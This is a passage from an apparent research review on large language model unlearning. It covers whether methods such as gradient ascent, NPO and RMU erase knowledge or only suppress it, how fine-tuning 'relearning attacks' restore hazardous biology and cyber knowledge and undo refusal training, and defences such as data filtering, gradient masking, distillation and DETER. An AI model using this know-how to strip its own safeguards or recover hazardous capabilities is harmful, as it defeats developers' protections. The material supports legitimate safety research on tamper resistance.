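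Chance is also an imperfect target. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a model that has forgotten a fact may still score above chance by ruling out implausible options among the invented wrong answers. Average accuracy can also hide uneven forgetting. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025), accuracy correlated at 0.93 with a finer measure of what models knew, but it missed particular concepts that had survived unlearning.

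Most tests also check only the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely word at each step. *Leak@k* (2025) measures what leaks over many answers to the same question, generated with some randomness, as is usual in deployed models. If an answer leaks in 2% of attempts, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it.

### What would count as erasure

In their survey, Sree Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the answer. In representation-level attenuation, its internal states also carry less of the content. The survey finds no method that achieves the third, true forgetting, which is the retraining standard that Yoon and colleagues defend.

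Inside the network, erasure would mean that the support for an answer is gone rather than outweighed by something else. Attempts to read the answer from the intermediate layers should succeed about as often as they would in a model that never learned the fact. That rate is usually chance, so a result well below chance suggests the fact is still stored but suppressed. Related facts should survive, because otherwise the answer may have disappeared only because something it depended on was removed. Relearning the fact should also take about as much training as teaching it to a fresh model, since it could be stored in a form that none of the internal measurements detect.

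Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU do not meet these conditions in the experiments here. SSIUU comes closest, because it reduces support across many layers and brings the internal readings to chance. Whether it erases the content is still open. TOFU could be used to test this by giving the same few biographies to a model treated with SSIUU and to one never trained on any of the authors, then checking whether the treated model recovers more of the rest.

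## How quickly unlearned content returns

Further training can restore a model's access to content it still stores or teach it content it has lost. Relearning experiments provide little evidence about erasure unless they distinguish between these cases, which requires comparison with a model that never learned the content.

### Telling recall from fresh learning

Suppose a model unlearns a list of birthdays, trains for 30 steps on the same list, and then gets every birthday right. Those steps may have uncovered birthdays that were still in the weights, or they may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a number of steps means little without a baseline. They therefore split the removed facts into two groups, T and V, so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. The measurement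 then goes as follows:

1. Unlearn T and V together.
2. Train the unlearned model on T alone.
3. Test it on V.
4. Give the same training and the same test to a model that never learned either group.

Suppose T contains the fact that Ada was born in 1931, and V contains the fact that Ben was born in 1958. The never-trained model can only guess Ben's birth year, however much it is trained on T, so an unlearned model that does better after training on T must have kept some information about Ben. Training on Ada's birth year can bring back Ben's because unlearning often suppresses all the facts in a similar way, for instance by making the model less likely to state any birth year, and training on T weakens that suppression for Ben too.

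Deeb and Roger also define complete removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a fully unlearned model's weights would show no predictable difference.

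The never-trained comparison used invented names with random years of birth. A model that had never seen the list was trained on four-fifths of it, then answered at most 31.2% of the remaining questions correctly. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the training had taught it almost nothing about the other birth years.

They also checked that the test could find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They trained birthdays into the first half of a network's layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning only on the second half, so the facts had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

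### The 88% result

Deeb and Roger then tested facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, and hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark. They unlearned these with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training on wrong answers, keeping the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge to 5% or less. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method.

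The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it can't fall to zero. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score 53%, which is about four-fifths of the original's lead over chance, so most of the knowledge had survived.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of unlearning until accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the event dates was still high after retraining. They also tried RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and retraining recovered the facts as well as it did in the original model.

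For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, RMU again left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, as the one in the hiding experiment did, that is about the level of the never-trained model. By this test, the two methods came close to erasing the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, where a model learns the facts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning them.

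A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was erased than a high rate is that it remained. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining the model on Ada's birthday might not restore Ben's, and the test would miss knowledge that was still there.

### Recovery from harmless text

Content can also return when the new training data comes from outside the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) unlearned hazardous knowledge and then trained the models on general, publicly available text about related subjects. They first checked that the text contained no direct answers to the test questions. A language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In a variant that unlearned through a small set of added weights, NPO lowered the average from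 5.92 to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08.

These grades measure how good and relevant an answer is. Gradient ascent and NPO can leave a model barely able to write, so part of the rise in grades may come from recovered fluency. The grades also compare the relearned model only with its own earlier versions, so they separate recall from fresh learning less cleanly than Deeb and Roger's design does.

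Hu and colleagues' experiment with TOFU is more convincing on this point. They made a model forget some invented authors, retrained it on text that left out one of each author's books, and checked whether it could name the missing book, which had a title it could not have guessed, such as "Le Petit Sultan". After light unlearning, the model named the missing book more than 70% of the time. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, so the amount of unlearning matters as well as the method.

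After unlearning with RMU, multiple-choice answers returned easily, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences about the removed content.

They attribute recovery to associations that unlearning leaves in place. To test this, they trained a model on long lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. If the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model produced it for every test prompt after 17 steps. With three occurrences the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. The link from "Anthony" to "Mark" had survived unlearning, much as the recovery postulate leaves a reasoner who gives up both $p$ and $q$ with the belief "if $p$ then $q$".

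They also varied the text used for retraining.

| Text used for relearning | How often "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that related text is better at bringing back unlearned content, but the form of the text seems to matter too. The Japanese text contained the name that was supposed to trigger the association, yet it did no better than gibberish. The female names, which shared only the form of the original lists, did twice as well.

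### Topic or sentence structure

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that a text's form matters more than its topic in restoring unlearned content. They retested a result from BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that sorts relearning texts into three levels of relevance, in which the most relevant texts had produced the most recovery. The three sets differ in size, and in BLUR the model made the same number of passes through each, so it received more updates from larger sets. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the difference disappeared. For a model that had unlearned *Harry Potter* trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

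They then set topic against form directly. A model that knew TOFU's 200 invented authors had to forget ten of them, and the test was whether it could give their full names. One relearning set asked other things about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different authors. To measure how alike two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, they used

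$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other and $|s|$ is the length of $s$. Similarity to the test questions averaged 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same people.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the ten authors' names, training on questions and answers about other facts from their lives restored none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on the names of other authors brought the forgotten names back within a few updates. NPO and an older method called SCRUB showed the same pattern.

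Yoon and colleagues trace this to the unlearning having mostly suppressed the wording of the answers. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a template, which recurs in many answers, and a name, which occurs in few. They found that unlearning had made the template less probable by a larger margin than the name, because every example in the forget set pushed against the same wording. Relearning on other authors restored the template, and the name came back as well.

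TOFU's setup favours finding this effect, because its questions follow rigid patterns and the model learned them by fine-tuning, in the same form it later had to forget. The similarity measure counts characters and doesn't account for grammar. Scores for the BLUR texts range only from 0.18 to 0.23, which is too narrow to explain much about why some texts work better than others.

Deeb and Roger's results only partly support the explanation. Their retraining questions shared the test's multiple-choice format but none of its useful content, so the shared format was evidently enough to bring the facts back. However, they had unlearned the facts as plain sentences, so retraining can't have worked just by restoring the exact wording that unlearning had suppressed.

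### Changes that relearning undoes

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in the geometry of the activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most from one piece of text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component, and how much of that movement relearning reversed:

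$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\ v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\ v_k\rangle}.$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means relearning undid the whole change, and 0 means it undid none of it.

Unlearning mostly moved the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes to minor components were much more durable. By approximating the network as linear near its starting weights, Xiao and colleagues derive

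$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. Suppose relearning has run long enough to undo 95% of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, it will have undone only 3%.

Dominant components encode features that many texts share, so every relearning example pushes them back in roughly the same direction. Different examples push minor components in directions that tend to cancel, because these components encode features specific to one text.

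Yoon and colleagues may have found the same effect as Xiao and colleagues. A sentence template is a feature that many texts share, and Xiao and colleagues list syntactic patterns among the things dominant components represent. If unlearning moves those components by suppressing templates, the two explanations describe the same process, but neither group tested this link. The associations that Hu and colleagues found could also contribute, since the model has to complete a restored sentence with the right name.

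### Three defences

Each defence tries to make the suppressed content harder to reach by a little training. Sharpness-aware unlearning does so by rehearsing the attack. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, train the model to keep its forget loss $\ell_f$ low even after the worst small change $\delta$ to its weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta; F) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; R)\Big].$$

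$\rho$ limits the size of the change. Plain unlearning can leave the model in a narrow valley, where a small step in the wrong direction brings the knowledge back. The inner maximum makes the model more likely to end up in a wide, flat valley.

Fan and colleagues combined this with NPO and tested it on hazardous biology. Before any relearning, accuracy was 26% with or without the defence. After one pass over 20 forget-set examples, accuracy rose to 43% with plain NPO and 30% with the defence. After 60 examples, it was 63% and 55%, so most of the protection was gone. The defence lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 44% to 42%. It also helped when the 60 examples came from unrelated material such as news stories and school mathematics. However, Xiao and colleagues found its benefits inconsistent on Deeb and Roger's test.

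As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions in the forget set so that they no longer shared a template. This cut their similarity to the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied set, relearning brought back none of the names. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage to the model. Its combined score on the authors it was supposed to keep was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original set.

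Both of those scores are poor. Even with paraphrasing, the model gave the correct answers about retained authors an average probability of only 0.06, so gradient ascent had seriously damaged the model. General damage could explain some of the shortfall in recovery, but it can't explain why the less damaged model recovered less.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, which directs the unlearning towards changes that last. They added it to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. They also combined it with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the weight updates themselves. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after relearning, alongside the original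 model's accuracy.

| | Hazardous cyber | Hazardous biology | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With minor component unlearning | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Minor component unlearning helps only a little by itself. CIR, which is also based on leaving the dominant components alone, accounts for most of the improvement. With both methods, accuracy on the biology questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. The 88% figure from 2024 therefore no longer describes the best methods, at least for sets of separate facts.

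A control experiment supports both the method and the explanation. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of directions from the activations, but chose them from the middle of the ranking or at random. Accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning was about 37%, the same as without the method, so the choice of directions matters.

It is less clear whether the best combination erases anything. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, minor components also recover with enough training steps, though they argue that the signal is too noisy for this to happen in practice. They didn't test whether hostile prompts or rounding the weights would bring the facts back, and rounding has exposed surviving knowledge in other unlearned models. The results show high tamper resistance against one kind of training, and a larger training budget might change them.

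Stronger protection against relearning can also reduce performance. Yang and colleagues varied the weight of SSIUU's penalty on counteracting neurons. A very small weight left the model open to relearning, but from 0.01 upwards, accuracy began to fall on unseen questions the model should still have been able to answer.

### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Some models don't relearn the content they lost, often because unlearning has badly damaged them. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that abilities the model was meant to keep also collapse. Ideally, unlearning would be irreversible and leave those abilities intact.

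The experiments mainly used Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, which was made to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single unlearning request, one pass over the forget set brought accuracy back close to its original level. Further experiments used 100 requests in a row, as a company might receive them over time, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. These are the results for gradient ascent.

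| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After unlearning at the two lower rates, the model seemed to have lost nearly everything, but relearning restored it all.

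The relearning data was the forget set itself, so the recovery on that set mixes recall with new learning. The extra training may be why the scores ended slightly above the original. The retain set is better evidence because its examples were not in the relearning data. Accuracy on them nevertheless rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the model must still have had those abilities when it scored 6.2%.

At the highest rate, the model permanently lost the content along with its general ability, and it could not learn the forget set even when trained on it directly. Restoring the content would probably take more training than teaching it to a healthy model that never had it. That would put the ratio $r$ above 1, which by that measure means the content is gone. NPO at the same rate had a less extreme result. Relearning raised its forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 57.0%, but its retain-set accuracy only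 reached 45.6%.

Accuracy alone was not enough to predict which models would recover, since 9.1% and 0.0% both look like total loss. Shifts in the activations were a clearer sign. Xu and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved each model's activations along their two main directions, and the average distance was about 12 in the model that recovered from 9.1% and 133 in the one that didn't recover.

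Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method called WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered to 53.5%, a net loss of 12 points in general performance. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is justified because this relearning used no forget-set examples, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

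### From facts to values

Nearly all of these experiments measure facts or memorised text. Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts that are independent of one another, and they note that it doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. It would have the same difficulty with values. Training a model to praise bad poems would probably make it readier to praise bad business plans, even if it had never flattered anyone before. Its flattery about business plans could therefore be newly learned rather than recovered, even if the training included no examples about business plans.

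For a value, the comparison would have to be of speed, which the cost ratio $r$ measures. No experiment described above measures $r$ for a value.

Yoon and colleagues come closest to testing a disposition. They compared unlearning with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, and found that retraining on similarly worded data reversed safety training far more easily. A refusal is a trained tendency that leaves the knowledge in place, so this is direct evidence that reweighting can be fragile. But the tendency that disappeared had been added recently by fine-tuning, so the result does not show how strongly a tendency from pretraining would resist correction, or how soon it would return afterward.

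Deeb and Roger's contrast between pretrained facts and fine-tuned birthdays suggests that how a model learned a value could also affect how easily that value can be removed. A habit of flattery that came from a faulty reward signal might be easier to remove than one learned from across human writing, though this extrapolates from a single set of invented birthdays.

The dispute over causes matters for how developers write corrective examples. If a developer corrects flattery with a thousand examples in which a user shares a poem and the model gives a frank opinion, the correction might become tied to that form of conversation. A business that later fine-tuned the model on friendly replies of the same form could undo the correction even if its data never mentioned flattery, and a filter that checks training data by topic would not flag that data. Varying the form of the examples would be a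 simple precaution, though the evidence for it comes from questions about authors' names.

Methods that avoid dominant components may work less well for correcting values than for removing facts. They work for facts because a fact is specific, and its traces can be separated from the features that many texts share. A tendency to flatter appears in many kinds of conversation, so it may depend on the shared features that these methods leave alone. If so, correcting it would require changing the dominant components, which relearning restores most easily.

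Testing these possibilities requires a model that never picked up the tendency, and to get one, researchers would have to filter the pretraining data.

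## Keeping content out during pretraining

Later training can teach a network content it never learned, but there is nothing to restore. The strongest argument for erasing is that a developer who keeps content out during pretraining doesn't have to find and remove it afterwards. A perfectly filtered model has a cost ratio $r$ of exactly 1, because it is itself the comparison model that never had the content.

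### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biology that could help someone build a weapon from the pretraining data. They had a language model compile a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model that judged whether the text concerned hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents didn't reach the classifier, so it needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the collection.

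They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' knowledge outside biology. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard pushes the activations on hazardous text to be orthogonal to the original ones. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking kept hazardous knowledge out of the answers about equally well.

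The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from hazardous biology papers, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result is more relevant to content that might return during routine updates.

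In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle, because the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking made models fail even when they were given the abstract, so it complements filtering. No combination of defences held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

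The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. Fine-tuning on this text often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the text helped the models guess by familiarising them with the concepts.

### Filtering words

Useful documents often contain a few unwanted sentences, and a model can learn from those. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

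They tested two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words, but training never rewards it for predicting them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Removal resembles what Delgrande calls forgetting, which deletes terms from the language.

The largest model trained with removal, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the compute ratio was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one answer to a health question described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The effect of filtering grew with model size.

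Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the method that scrambles a finished model's activations, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens, the one with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one with removal 13 times as many. So $r$ for RMU is about 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model stands in for one that never learned medicine. The document-filtered model had evidently learned a fair amount of medicine, so using it as the baseline makes RMU look closer to erasure than it is.

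Models trained on data filtered of medical content could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model trained with removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without a notable increase in refusals of other requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

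### Confining content to removable weights

Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. They propose selective gradient masking, which lets the model read everything but controls where it stores the unwanted subject. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer and proceeded as follows:

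1. Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights.
2. A tenth of the other articles pass through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because biology articles that slip through in step 3 still mostly change the reserved weights, which already handle that subject. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

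The table shows how much biology text each Wikipedia model needed before it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary pretraining | 13 million |
| Dropping biology articles | 85 million |
| Dropping biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Measured against the strictest filter, $r$ is about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for selective gradient masking. Selective gradient masking erases content in the full sense, because the network had learned the content and then lost it. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The models were small, with at most 254 million parameters, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. The developer also has to choose the unwanted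 subject before training begins.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the idea to already pretrained models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They copy the experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. They then train only the copies on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, which never passes through the copies. Finally, they delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

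A 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 answered 32.4% of hazardous biology questions correctly after REX, and 42.8% after a further 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. With RMU alone, the best of the older methods, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in REX the developer reattaches the removed experts during this fine-tuning, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training revives, and removes them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have these experts, so the result is better evidence about a developer's own updates than about an attack.

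### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, is another way to leave content behind. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model's behaviour reveals little about whether content has been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

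By the usual tests, a bilingual model trained to match an English-only model's outputs would have unlearned Korean perfectly. But when both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual one recovered much faster. A third network, trained on the same outputs from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had behaved alike before fine-tuning, but the bilingual one had retained Korean ability that its outputs didn't show.

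Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted content, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning as the teacher. The new network copies the teacher's behavior without acquiring the content that the teacher only suppresses. It relearned that content much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Many companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, and they could add an unlearning step first.

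Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

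These results come from tests on languages and arithmetic in small models. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%, and other methods could match that trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the short repair phase, which used data equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

The student's resistance also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and had lost some permitted skills produced a less resistant student than a teacher that solved 1.3%.

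### Suppressing content as the model learns

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go beyond filtering by also using the withheld text to train models against the subject. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch and, like Rathi and Radford, used medicine as the test domain.

A classifier ranked the pretraining documents by medical content. Glarou and Jaggi removed the top-ranked documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of that text for suppression. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on it. In simplified form, this step is

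$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; D_{\text{med}}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the medical text $D_{\text{med}}$, $\eta$ is the current learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of suppression. They used $c = 5$ for most models and $c = 3$ for the largest.

Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here it did limited damage. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the normal training steps in between keep supporting useful predictions. Training software tracks running averages of past gradients, and they kept a separate set for the suppression steps. When the two kinds of step shared these averages in the smallest model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Sharing them also seemed to suppress medicine more thoroughly, but nearly all of the extra suppression vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

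They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results at the largest size. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one before fine-tuning, measured by the probability it assigned to the correct answers to test questions.

| Method | Tokens needed to restore medicine | Compared with filtering | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology |
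|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

RMU did the most damage to medicine before fine-tuning, but that damage was nearly the quickest to repair. DETER harmed biology somewhat more than filtering alone did and about half as much as RMU. In the smallest model, DETER did more damage to biology (1.01, compared with 0.49 for filtering), and restoring medicine took only three times as many tokens as after filtering. Suppression therefore became stronger and more selective as the models grew. Starting suppression later in pretraining can make it stronger, but at 521 million parameters this raised the damage to biology from 0.70 to 1.02.

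If the document-filtered model counts as one that never learned medicine, $r$ for DETER is about 20. Against the token-filtered model, it is about 9. Either way, teaching this model medicine took more work than teaching one that had never learned it, so something in its weights must have hindered the learning. That could be an obstacle built on top of surviving medical knowledge or a network with fewer useful features for learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi leave this open. Developers want a high $r$, but above 1 it measures resistance to learning and doesn't prove that the medical knowledge is gone.

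Two million tokens is a small amount of text, roughly a few hundred research papers or 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every model caught up within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. Part of that recovery may have been adaptation to the style of research papers, because on medical test questions the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one when the attack ended, though no further behind than the token-filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from only one random starting point and did not test real hazardous knowledge, so the twentyfold figure may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

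### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks, a skill that overlaps with a useful one, from the training of its open-weight model. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

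According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot AI removed security data from mid-training, a stage that follows pretraining, and from reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks in both. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the cuts came too late to affect K3's original pretraining.

Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The version without cuts gained 57 points over it, and the released model gained 48, more than four-fifths as much, without the security data. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program, and Moonshot was deliberately improving its model's coding. Some of the ability may also date from Kimi K3's pretraining. Removing the documents about a skill achieves little if the model can build that skill from others it keeps.

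### Why a value has no documents to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for hazardous biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A model can't work out from general reading which mutations a virus showed in a particular experiment. They expect filtering to work less well on propensities, because a model can show them without precise knowledge.

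Rathi and Radford make the related point that medicine has its own vocabulary, which a filter can find and a model can detect as unfamiliar. Toxic text, however, mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. Flattery is even harder to pick out. "What a wonderful poem" could be flattery or an honest verdict, depending on how good the poem is, so a classifier would have to judge the poem itself.

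Even a perfect classifier for flattery might not help much. Flattery is so common in human writing that a model trained without any of it would know less about how people treat one another. The model might also learn to flatter from the remaining text, since predicting what a person would like to hear is most of the skill required, much as understanding code is most of the skill required to attack it.

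Suppression during pretraining requires less complete labelling. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to only part of the medical text, and the models also became worse at medical papers and exam questions outside that text. A developer could train against examples of flattery in the same way, but this would probably impair deserved praise much more than suppressing medical text impaired knowledge of biology, because flattery and deserved praise use the same words. Selective gradient masking would face the same difficulty, since a network that uses shared features for both kinds of praise is unlikely to store them separately.

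Distillation is the best candidate for removing a value because it starts from behaviour and needs no list of documents. If unlearning or fine-tuning could produce a teacher model that never flattered, a new network trained on its outputs might learn its candour without the suppressed tendency to flatter. The teacher would have to be candid in every kind of conversation that the student learned from, and a tendency to flatter only in some contexts is easy to miss. Lee and colleagues tested distillation on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so whether it can remove a value is unknown.

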